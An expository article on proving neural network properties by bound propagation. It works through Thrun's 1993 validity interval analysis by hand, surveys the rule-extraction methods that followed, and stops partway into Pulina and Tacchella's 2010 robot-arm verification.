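# Verifying neural networks by propagating input bounds to output bounds, from Thrun's 1993 method to current verifiers

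## Testing a network and proving a property of it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, rather than test, how a neural network behaves. A typical result has the form "for every input in this region, the output stays within these limits". One way to prove such a statement is bound propagation, which uses the limits on the inputs to calculate limits that the neurons in the first layer cannot exceed, then uses those to calculate limits for the second layer, and so on to the output. Sebastian Thrun published a method of this kind, called validity interval analysis, in 1993. Bound propagation is now central to the field. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's annual competition in 2026, combines it with a search through separate cases (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

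A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, with no loops. Each layer applies an affine map, z = Wa + b, to the list a from the previous layer. That is, each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, one entry of z. An activation function σ is then applied to each pre-activation separately, and the values σ(z) go on to the next layer. The last layer usually has only the affine map. Training sets the weights and biases, and they stay fixed during verification.

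Two activation functions matter most here. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along a smooth S-shaped curve. ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without an activation function between them, a stack of affine maps would be equivalent to a single affine map, which would be easy to verify. Neither function decreases as z grows, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) notes that verification methods later rely on this property. ReLU is also piecewise linear, so a ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the output is an affine function of the input.

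Many networks that people want to verify are classifiers. A classifier outputs one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

### What a test leaves open

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to run it on data held back from training and count the errors. This gives a good estimate of how often it will fail on similar data, but no guarantee about any input outside the test set. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark on software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

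A neural network can fail on an input very close to one it handles correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes a person could hardly see could make a network misclassify an image. It found them by searching for the small change that would most increase the network's error. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported changing the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

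"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives an explanation that needs only one neuron. If the neuron has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, then moving every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the pre-activation by εmn. For an image of 784 pixels, with ε and m both 0.1, the rise is 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, the typical shift is εm√n, or 0.28. A tester who adds random noise to images could therefore go on for a very long time without finding the combination of changes that causes the large rise.

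Training is not the only culprit. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks, a common design for images, have adversarial examples even when their weights are random. Under mild assumptions, which include a smooth activation function, a single small step along the gradient very probably flips the answer. (The gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest.)

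Training classifiers to resist such changes has not solved the problem. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, selected four high-performing classifiers trained this way. The best of them labels 79.7% of a sample of ordinary photographs correctly, and 62.3% when an attack may alter each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 classifiers trained to resist attacks. The most robust one's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, falls from 93.6% to 75.28% under attacks of up to 8/255.

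An attack is a much better test than random noise because it uses the gradient to search for a change that causes an error, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps towards a wrong answer while staying within the permitted changes. After 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the network still classified the digit as an eight. Exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

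In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how often an attack misses errors, using a method that determined for every test image whether an allowed change could cause an error. For a digit classifier whose pixels could each move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack put the error rate at 22.70%, while the true rate was 25.79%. For a network tested at 0.4, the two figures were 39.22% and 48.98%, so the attack had missed about one test image in ten. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted errors, and kept only errors that a strong attack could not find.

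The number of possible digital images is finite but too large to test them all. Even if each of 784 pixels can only stay as it is or move one step up or down, there are more than 10^374 images to try. A proof avoids testing each image by working from the network's weights, which determine the output for every input.

### Properties and verdicts

A property here consists of a region of inputs and a constraint on outputs. It is true if every input in the region gives an output that satisfies the constraint. Albarghouthi calls these two parts the precondition and the postcondition, and his examples include image recognition and aircraft collision avoidance. The most common region is a box, which sets a separate lower and upper limit for each input variable.

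A counterexample is an input in the region for which the network's output violates the constraint. An adversarial example, for instance, is a counterexample to the property that small changes to the input don't change the network's answer. One counterexample is enough to refute a property, and anyone can check it by running the network once, but there is no equally simple way to confirm that a property is true.

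A verification tool reports that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, earns nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

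A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Completeness can take a lot of computation because the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete method with a time limit also leaves some questions unanswered, so the distinction between complete and incomplete methods is less sharp in practice.

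Bound propagation is sound because it over-approximates. The exact set of outputs that a region of inputs can produce may have a complicated shape, so the method computes a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it, such as an interval. If every value in the larger set satisfies the constraint, then so does every real output, and the property holds. If some value in the larger set violates the constraint, that value may be one that no input produces, so the method has to answer "unknown", even where the property is true. Much of the research on bound propagation aims to shrink the larger set without taking too much computing time.

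### Reducing a property to one number

Local robustness is the property that a classifier's answer does not change within a small region around one input. Take an image x₀ whose correct class is c, and let the region be the box of all images x in which every pixel is within ε of its value in x₀. Write s_c(x) for the score of class c. The classifier answers c throughout the box exactly when

s_c(x) − s_j(x) > 0 for every x in the box and every other class j.

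Each of these differences is a margin. With ten classes there are nine margins to keep above zero, and Zhou and colleagues bound a single quantity, the smallest of the nine.

It pays to bound the margin itself rather than the two scores. Suppose that over the box the correct class scores between 3 and 6 and a rival class between 2 and 5. The ranges overlap, so by themselves they prove nothing. Yet if the two scores rise and fall together, the margin may be 1 everywhere. Keeping track of this is easy in the last layer. Both scores are affine functions of the last hidden layer a, say s_c = w_c·a + b_c and s_j = w_j·a + b_j, and so their difference is affine too:

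s_c − s_j = (w_c − w_j)·a + (b_c − b_j).

Gowal and colleagues therefore replace the last layer with one that computes the margins directly, which gives tighter bounds than bounding the scores first and then subtracting.

The same construction works for any linear constraint on the outputs. To show that v·y > d, where y is the list of outputs, v a list of coefficients and d a number, Bunel and colleagues add a final neuron with weights v and bias −d. The property holds if the smallest value of that neuron over the region is positive. Otherwise, any input that gives the smallest value is a counterexample. Constraints joined by "and" or "or" need a few more similar layers. Any sound lower bound above zero on the final neuron's value is enough to prove the property, so a verifier doesn't have to compute the exact minimum.

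### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The property to prove is that y < 2.5 for every input in the box. Because the network has a single output, it is simpler to look for an upper bound on y and compare it with 2.5 than to add a final neuron computing 2.5 − y, which would put the property in the form above. Both pre-activations run from −2 to 2 over the box, so each neuron is off for some inputs and on for others. Researchers call such a ReLU neuron unstable, and unstable neurons are what make verification difficult.

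This network is simple enough for an exact answer. ReLU is a convex function, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. ReLU of an affine function of the inputs is also convex, and so is a sum of convex functions, so y is convex. A convex function on a line segment is largest at one of the ends. Every point of the square lies on a horizontal segment between the left and right sides, and every point of those sides lies between two corners, so the largest value of y occurs at one of the four corners.

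| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of y is 2, so the claim y < 2.5 is true with a margin of 0.5. The maximum is reached along the whole side x1 = 1, where y = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2.

Checking the corners is a proof here only because y is convex. If the output weights have different signs, the check can fail. For example, −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is −1 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1, but 0 in the middle. Trained networks mix positive and negative weights. Even for a convex network, there are soon too many corners to check, since a box with 784 inputs has 2^784 of them.

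A general method has to find its bound some other way, and on this network the bound can exceed the true maximum by any amount less than 0.5 and still prove the claim. The neurons h1 and h2 can each reach 2, but not at the same time, because h1 is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then h2 is 0. A method that bounds the two neurons separately, without accounting for their shared inputs, cannot rule out that both are large at once.

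## Validity interval analysis, Thrun's method of 1993

In the early 1990s, several research groups tried to make neural networks easier to understand by converting them into lists of if-then rules. Most groups wrote one rule, or a small set of rules, for each neuron. This works best when neurons have few incoming connections or are always either fully on or fully off, and some groups trained their networks specially to meet these conditions. Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, wanted rules for ordinary networks, where a single hidden neuron often has no clear meaning of its own. Each of his rules covers the whole network and has the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the answer is this class." Such a rule is a property of the network, and Thrun needed a way to prove it.

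Thrun called his proof method validity interval analysis and described it in a technical report of May 1993, *Extracting provably correct rules from artificial neural networks*. His shorter conference paper, *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), gives the algorithm step by step. It refers readers to the 1993 report for more detail and for two extensions, one to networks with several outputs and one to rules stated as arbitrary linear constraints.

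*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines bound propagation as deriving bounds on a network's output from bounds on its input. Interval arithmetic is the simplest kind. Thrun's method also derives output bounds from input bounds, but unlike interval arithmetic, it works backward too. A limit on the output can tighten the limits on the hidden neurons, and those can tighten the limits on the inputs. The proof for the small example network depends on this backward step.

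### An interval for every unit

Thrun uses the word "unit" for both inputs and neurons. Each unit i has an activation aᵢ, which is the input value for an input unit and the output of the activation function for a neuron. The method gives each unit a validity interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] and requires aᵢ to lie inside it. A user who knows nothing about a unit gives it the interval [0, 1], because a sigmoid's output always lies in that range. The user can give any unit, including a hidden one, a narrower interval to express an assumption, such as that the first input is between 0.2 and 0.4 or that the output is at most 0.5.

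Running the network on one input produces one activation for every unit. Thrun calls such a list of activations admissible if each activation lies in its unit's interval. A set of intervals is consistent if at least one admissible list exists, and inconsistent otherwise. The algorithm tries to detect inconsistency by repeatedly shrinking the intervals, removing only values that provably conflict with the other intervals.

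### Linear programs for one layer of weights

Consider one layer of weights, connecting an earlier layer of units P to a later layer S. The pre-activation zᵢ of a unit i in S is linear in the activations of P, but its activation aᵢ = σ(zᵢ) is not, because σ is a sigmoid. Thrun therefore converts the interval on each activation into an interval on its pre-activation. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so it has an inverse, σ⁻¹(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)), and aᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ exactly when zᵢ lies between σ⁻¹(lᵢ) and σ⁻¹(uᵢ). For example, an activation between 0.5 and 0.9 requires a pre-activation between 0 and about 2.20. Since σ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity and σ⁻¹(1) is plus infinity, the default interval [0, 1] does not restrict the pre-activation.

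The intervals of both layers now give linear constraints on the activations in P:

lₖ ≤ aₖ ≤ uₖ for every unit k in P,

σ⁻¹(lᵢ) ≤ Σₖ wᵢₖaₖ + bᵢ ≤ σ⁻¹(uᵢ) for every unit i in S.

Here wᵢₖ is the weight on the connection from unit k to unit i, and bᵢ is the bias of unit i. Finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints is called linear programming, and efficient algorithms for it already existed. Thrun used the simplex algorithm, which returns the true optimum or reports that no values satisfy all the constraints.

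The method solves these linear programs in two phases. The forward phase tightens the limits of the later layer. For each unit i in S, it finds the smallest and largest zᵢ under all the constraints, applies σ to both, and replaces either of the unit's old limits if the new one is tighter. The backward phase tightens the limits of the earlier layer. For each unit k in P, it finds the smallest and largest aₖ under the same constraints and keeps each new limit that is tighter than the old one.

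A sigmoid neuron with two inputs, a₁ and a₂, each between 0 and 1, and pre-activation z = 4a₁ + 4a₂ − 6 illustrates both phases. If we assume that its output is at least 0.5, then z must be at least 0, so a₁ + a₂ must be at least 1.5. In the forward phase, the largest possible z is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the output lies between 0.5 and 0.88. In the backward phase, each input must be at least 0.5 because the other contributes at most 1 to the sum, so both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. If we had instead assumed that the output is at least 0.9, z would have had to be at least about 2.20. No inputs between 0 and 1 achieve that, so the linear program would have had no solution.

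The names of the phases are slightly misleading, because the forward phase also uses information from the later layer. It calculates the largest value of each neuron in S using only inputs that keep the other neurons in S within their intervals. A lower limit on one neuron can therefore reduce the upper limit on another in S. Ordinary forward propagation bounds each neuron using only the previous layer.

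In a deeper network, the method works through the layers of weights one at a time, then repeats. Successive layers of weights share the units between them, so when one linear program narrows a hidden unit's interval, the next one starts with a tighter constraint. Repeated passes carry limits through the network in both directions. Thrun describes the algorithm for fully connected layers to keep the notation simple. He says it also applies to networks without a strict layer structure and to recurrent networks, which contain loops, but he doesn't examine either case in the 1994 paper.

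### Why no admissible activation is lost

Suppose that some input produces activations that all lie in the current intervals. The activations of layer P satisfy the first set of constraints by definition. They also satisfy the second set, because the sigmoid maps each zᵢ to aᵢ, which lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. They are therefore among the feasible solutions of the linear program. Its minimum can't be above their values and its maximum can't be below them, so the activations also lie within the new limits. Since this holds for every update, repeated updates never remove an admissible list of activations.

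If a linear program has no solution, no admissible list existed and the original intervals were inconsistent. The procedure can also stop at any time and remain sound, because the intervals still contain the values in every admissible list, though they may be wider than necessary.

Because a limit can only tighten or stay where it is, Thrun concludes that the procedure converges. He doesn't say in the 1994 paper how many passes this takes, only that convergence was reasonably fast in his experiments. In *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, Maire (2000) proved that one run is always enough for a network with a single layer of weights. The new limits exclude none of the linear programs' solutions, so a second run would search the same set and return the same limits. For networks with several layers, Maire showed that convergence has an exponential average rate, meaning roughly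 that the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor with each pass. A particular network can be much slower than this average.

### Proof by refutation

Thrun tries to prove a rule by contradiction. Suppose a network has one output unit and assigns an input to class C whenever the output is above a threshold θ. The rule to prove is that every input in some box belongs to C. The method gives the input units the box's intervals and the output unit the interval from 0 to θ, which is the opposite of the conclusion. The hidden units start with their default intervals. Any admissible list of activations would then come from running the network on a counterexample. If the method finds the intervals inconsistent, there is no counterexample and the rule holds.

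Thrun's wording here is a little loose. He writes that an inconsistency proves the opposite rule, "if the input is in the box then the class is not C", to be incorrect, and that the original rule therefore holds. But a single input in the box that belongs to C would refute the opposite rule without settling the class of the other inputs. The proof needs the stronger statement that no input in the box falls outside C, which the inconsistency does show.

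A classifier with several outputs needs one run for each rival class. Each run starts from the assumption that the margin over that rival is zero or less, and the rule holds if every run ends in an inconsistency.

Later accounts sometimes confuse the method's two outcomes. Zilke, in a thesis on extracting rules from deep neural networks, quotes the 1993 report as naming "two possible outcomes", convergence and contradiction, and describes convergence as the outcome that certifies a rule. In the 1994 procedure, a contradiction certifies the rule, and convergence without one means the method has failed to prove it. Zilke also classes the method with those that treat a network as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs, but Thrun's linear programs contain every weight and bias in the network. The label may come from Thrun's statement that he analyses networks as a whole.

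### Refuting y ≥ 2.5 in the example network

In the small network from the previous section, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The assumption to refute is y ≥ 2.5.

Thrun used sigmoids, and this network has ReLUs. His step back through the activation function requires only that the function be monotonic, which ReLU is. ReLU has no inverse, since it sends every negative pre-activation to zero, but the pre-activations that put a ReLU neuron in a given interval still form an interval. If h1 lies between 0.5 and 2, so does x1 + x2. If h1 lies between 0 and 2, x1 + x2 can be anything up to 2. Both constraints are linear, and the rest of the method works as before. The default interval for a ReLU neuron runs from 0 to infinity instead of 0 to 1. The output neuron has no activation function, so its limits apply directly to the weighted sum.

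The first forward calculation gives both pre-activations a range from −2 to 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2 and y is at most 4. Propagating the input bounds forward gives no tighter bound on y, and a bound of 4 is too loose to show whether y can exceed 2.5.

The next step applies the assumption to the second layer of weights. If h1 + h2 is at least 2.5 and h2 is at most 2, then h1 is at least 0.5. By the same reasoning, h2 is at least 0.5. Both neurons must therefore be on, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.5.

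In the first layer of weights, the forward phase maximizes x1 + x2 under these constraints. Since x1 − x2 is at least 0.5 and x1 is at most 1, x2 is at most 0.5. The sum x1 + x2 is then at most 1.5, which lowers the upper limit on h1 from 2 to 1.5. The upper limit on h2 falls in the same way, with the sign of x2 reversed. This completes the first round, if a round means one backward step through the second layer of weights and one forward step through the first.

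In the second round, h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5 and h2 ≤ 1.5 imply h1 ≥ 1, and h2 ≥ 1 follows in the same way. Because x1 − x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ 1, we have x2 ≤ 0 and therefore x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The upper limits on h1 and h2 both fall to 1.

| After | Lower limit on h1 and h2 | Upper limit on h1 and h2 | Largest possible h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forward calculation | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Round 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

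The sum of h1 and h2 is now at most 2, which contradicts the assumption that it is at least 2.5. The linear program for the second layer therefore has no solution, which proves y < 2.5 for every input in the box.

The same calculation works for any threshold t above 2. If the upper limit on each neuron is u, the assumption y ≥ t raises the lower limits to t − u, and the first layer then reduces the upper limits to 2 − (t − u), which equals u − (t − 2). Each round therefore lowers the upper limits by t − 2, and the method refutes the assumption when the two upper limits add up to less than t. This takes two rounds for t = 2.5, 100 rounds for t = 2.01 and 1,000 rounds for t = 2.001.

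For each layer of weights, a full pass solves two linear programs for every unit the layer connects. This network needs 14 per pass, or about 1,400 in total for t = 2.01. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs would need 1,988 per pass, all of them much larger. Thrun lists speed first among the method's limitations.

Progress is slow because each of Thrun's linear programs covers one layer of weights, and they exchange only a lower and an upper limit for each hidden neuron. The constraint on the sum h1 + h2 never reaches the first layer, only its effect on each neuron separately, so the method has to recover the rest a little at a time. After the first half of round 1, both neurons are known to be on, so h1 + h2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2. A single linear program covering both layers would therefore find the contradiction immediately for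 any t above 2.

### When the method finds no inconsistency

In the example, the limits don't move for t = 2 or t = 1.8. For t = 2 they shouldn't lead to a contradiction, because y equals 2 wherever x1 = 1. For t = 1.8, every input with y ≥ 1.8 has x1 at least 0.8, but the method still leaves the whole square to search for counterexamples. The final intervals always contain every counterexample, so they can narrow a search, but they can also contain many other points.

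Intervals can also stop shrinking when the property is true. Adding one neuron to the example is enough to cause this. Let h3 = ReLU(−2·x1), and let the output be h1 + h2 + h3. The output is still a convex function, so its maximum over the square is at a corner, and it equals 2 at all four corners. The claim that the output stays below 2.5 is therefore still true.

To refute the opposite, the method starts from an upper limit of 2 on each of the three neurons. Any one of them can be zero while the other two add up to 2.5 or more, so the second layer of weights gives no lower limit above 0. The first layer can't narrow the intervals either, because every input in the square already keeps all three neurons between 0 and 2. Each layer is consistent with the intervals on its own, so the procedure stops after the first pass without a contradiction, and more passes would not help. The same happens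 for every threshold up to 4. Above 4, all three neurons would have to be on together, which would require x1 to be both positive and negative, so the method refutes the assumption at once. The best upper bound it can prove is therefore 4, compared with 6 from forward propagation alone and a true maximum of 2.

The proof succeeds if we cut the square in two at x1 = 0 and run the method on each half. On the right half, h3 is always zero, which leaves the original network. On the left half, h1 and h2 start with upper bounds of 1, and a few rounds lower those bounds to zero. Thrun proposed splitting boxes like this as part of one strategy for searching for rules.

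Thrun knew that his method could miss true rules, and gave the reason: linear programming handles each layer of weights independently, which makes the refinement "overly careful". There is also a general reason to expect gaps of this kind. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is to decide whether given rules apply to a network, whether they contradict each other and whether they cover every input. For ReLU networks and for networks with yes-or-no values, most of these problems are co-NP-complete. For the question of whether a rule applies, this means that nobody knows a way to produce a short proof for every rule that is true. (Wurm also writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously attempted to verify extracted rules, which overlooks Thrun.)

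Thrun considered replacing the linear programs with nonlinear optimisation over several layers at once. This could prove more rules, but he warned that efficient methods of that type might also produce rules that don't describe the network accurately. A nonlinear optimiser can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the true maximum. An upper limit taken from such a point could exclude activations that the network produces, and a false rule could then pass as proved. Linear programs avoid this problem because any local maximum is also the overall maximum.

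## Thrun's experiments and the methods that followed before 2017

Thrun proved properties of networks to explain them, and each rule he extracted holds at every point of its box. Other rule-extraction methods of the 1990s did not guarantee this, usually in order to produce shorter rules or save computing time.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turned a set of existing if-then rules into a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted improved rules, one from each neuron. For the extraction, they assumed that every neuron is either almost fully on or almost fully off. They grouped a neuron's incoming connections by weight, gave each connection its group's average weight, dropped the groups that seemed to make no difference, and retrained the biases. The resulting rule might be "if three of these four conditions hold, then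 A". Averaging and dropping weights changes what the network computes, and Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that the extracted rules can yield conclusions that the network doesn't and miss some that it does. They saw no way to limit such errors short of copying the network exactly.

Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, sends inputs to a network and builds a decision tree from the outputs, without using the weights. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a class. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. In their experiments, it stopped dividing a group of inputs once a test showed with 95% confidence that at least 95% of them belonged to one class. The finished trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples, depending on the task. A region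 that passes TREPAN's test can still contain counterexamples, which Thrun's method does not allow.

### Two ways to search for rules

Validity interval analysis can check a rule, but something else has to propose it. Thrun described two searches.

One search starts from a single training example, which is a box of zero size, so the method trivially confirms its class. The search then enlarges the box slightly, checks the new rule, and repeats. The box can stop growing because it has reached inputs of another class, or because the bounds have become too loose to prove a true rule.

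The other search starts from the most general rules, "everything is in class C" and "nothing is in class C". It keeps each rule that the method proves and replaces each unproved rule with more specific ones that together cover the same inputs, for example by splitting the box. It continues until the proved rules cover the whole input space. With continuous inputs the search may never finish, because a box that straddles the boundary between two classes satisfies neither rule, however small it is. Verifiers from 2017 on also split boxes, but usually to prove or disprove one given property.

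Thrun also suggested training a decision tree on the network's training data and using validity interval analysis to check the tree's rules. The tree would generate candidate rules with little computation, and any rule the analysis confirmed would hold for the network.

### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment concerned a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a robot arm with five joints mounted on a table. Some combinations of joint angles would drive the tip of the arm into the table. Using 8,192 examples, he trained a network with five hidden units to calculate the tip's position and its angle to the table from the joint angles. A combination counts as safe if the tip's height is zero or more. (The paper gives the network four input units, which must be a slip, because the arm has five joints and the rules bound five angles.)

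He used the search that grows boxes from single points, and started a new rule from each randomly chosen combination of angles that no existing rule covered. The table gives his average results, with safe and unsafe rules counted together.

| Rules extracted | Average share of the input space per rule | Share covered by all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
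| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

In the text, however, Thrun writes that 11 rules are enough on average to cover more than half of the space. That can't be right if 100 rules cover 47.8%. A number somewhat above 100 would fit the table.

The rules overlap heavily. Ten rules that each cover 9.79% of the input space would cover almost all of it if they were disjoint, but together they cover less than a third. The volumes of the first 10,000 rules add up to 33.5 times the input space, so a covered point lies in about 40 rules on average. Each rule is true of the network, but the list is too long and repetitive to be worth reading. Craven and Shavlik similarly complained that Thrun had not developed a search method that could find concise sets of rules. Thrun had suggested combining his method with an earlier search method of theirs, which he described as more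 efficient.

Some individual rules were simple. One search started from the joint angles 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, with a lower and an upper bound for each joint. It removed eight of these ten bounds, leaving the rule that the arm is safe if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule alone covers 17.1% of the space. Starting points with the arm's tip close to the table gave much smaller boxes.

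Thrun attributed the incomplete coverage to the highly nonlinear boundary between safe and unsafe positions. But boxes cannot exactly fill a region with even a straight boundary if that boundary is slanted relative to the axes. In the small example network, y is at most 1 exactly when x1 ≤ 0.5, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1, a region that makes up 68.75% of the square. The rule "if x1 ≤ 0 then y ≤ 1" covers 50% of the square. A second rule, for x1 up to 0.5 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, raises this to 62.5%. The missing 6.25% lies in two triangles along the slanted edges. With n + 1 boxes, the smallest possible gap is 6.25%/n of the square, so halving the gap takes about twice as many rules, even with a method that could prove every true rule.

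Another limitation of Thrun's proofs about the arm is that a rule ending in "safe" guarantees only that the network predicts a height of at least zero throughout the box. Whether the real arm clears the table also depends on the network's accuracy, and Thrun called the network a "considerably accurate model" without giving an error figure.

Thrun also tried the method on the MONK's problems, small artificial classification tasks that researchers used to compare learning methods. He used the network weights originally published for these problems and recovered compact versions of the concepts the networks had been trained to recognise. The inputs in these problems take only a few discrete values, so slanted boundaries cause much less difficulty.

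### Thrun's own list of limits

The computation needed to solve the linear programs, the first item on Thrun's list, grows further when a search has to check many possible rules. He nevertheless reported extracting rules from larger networks in reasonable time.

Thrun also found the language of the rules too narrow, even though his 1993 report had already extended it from boxes to arbitrary linear constraints. Linear constraints are enough in the small example, where the three inequalities above make a single rule that covers the whole region where y ≤ 1. But no finite set of them can describe a curved boundary exactly.

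In the same paper, Thrun thought the method promising for deep networks because its rules stay accurate whatever the network's size, while approximate extraction can accumulate errors from layer to layer. The rules do stay accurate, but the looseness from treating each layer of weights separately can build up with depth, and the method then proves fewer and smaller rules.

Thrun doubted that any technique would turn every network into a compact set of rules. "Neural networks are their own best description", he wrote. Verification avoids this difficulty because the user supplies the property and the proof doesn't need to be readable.

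### Working backward with polyhedra and intervals

Rule-extraction researchers continued to read Thrun's work. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* lists his 1993 report among its references, and Maire studied the convergence of validity interval analysis in a 2000 paper.

A year earlier, *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (Maire, 1999) had treated rule extraction as an inversion problem, in which the goal is to find all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. Maire's method carries unions of polyhedra, which are regions defined by linear constraints, backward through the network. Unlike a box, a polyhedron can represent a dependence between neurons, such as one being large only when another is. The paper's abstract doesn't mention Thrun's method.

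In the example network, validity interval analysis leaves the whole square as possible inputs for y ≥ 1.8. Working backward with polyhedra, we keep the constraint h1 + h2 ≥ 1.8 as it is and consider which neurons are on. If both are on, the sum is 2·x1, so x1 must be at least 0.9. If only h1 is on, x1 + x2 must be at least 1.8, and if only h2 is on, x1 − x2 must be at least 1.8. If neither is on, y is zero, so no inputs satisfy the constraint. The exact set of possible inputs is therefore a union of three polyhedra that fill 5.25% of the square. For y ≥ 2.5, all the cases are empty, which proves the original property without repeated rounds.

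Each ReLU neuron can double the number of pieces, so 20 neurons could produce about a million. With sigmoids, the backward step also bends flat sides into curved ones, which polyhedra can only approximate. Maire reports that the rules can be made to match the network as closely as the user wants.

In 2003, Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, returned to boxes but did not use linear programs. They choose a target interval for each output, from 0.5 to 1 for the desired class and from 0 to 0.5 for the others. Starting from a single input point, they propagate intervals forward to get an interval for each output and measure how far its ends are from the target's. They then use gradient descent, the method used to train networks, to move the limits of the input box and reduce that distance. The point usually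 grows into a box that touches the edge of its class. If the calculated output intervals end up inside the targets, the box is a proved rule.

They cite Thrun's conference paper, but only in a list of existing extraction methods, which doesn't show that they built on his method. They take the idea of inverting a network from Linden and Kindermann's 1989 work. In *Rule extraction from neural networks by interval propagation*, Palade, Neagu and Puscasu also combined interval propagation with network inversion and tested the result on a control problem.

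Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues covered the input space with a grid of starting points. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and they used only tasks with at most six inputs. For the first MONK's problem, an average of 8,900 rules covered 81.1% of the points at which exactly one output was active, and a finer grid with 47,211 rules covered 81.3%. On two other tasks, the finer grid lowered coverage by 7 to 10 percentage points, which they do not explain. In their most striking result, a single rule covered over 85% of the space. This reflects the network as much as the method, since that network must give the same answer across most of the space.

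Interval methods also appeared outside rule extraction. De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, looked for the best output a network can produce within a given set of inputs, with guaranteed bounds on the answer, a problem that arises in reinforcement learning. Adam, Karras and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity through interval analysis*, worked backward from outputs to estimate where a network is reliable.

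### A second robot arm, in 2010

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella came to the problem from software verification. They wrote in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated formal verification of this kind of machine learning, and they didn't cite Thrun. But Thrun had proved properties of a sigmoid network 17 years earlier, and his example, like theirs, was a network that predicts the position of a robot arm. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) nevertheless dates the subject from Pulina and Tacchella's "seminal contribution".

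Their network had three hidden sigmoid neurons and predicted one coordinate of the tip of a six-jointed PUMA 500 arm. All 141 training examples had positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and they wanted to prove that the network's predictions also stay in that range.

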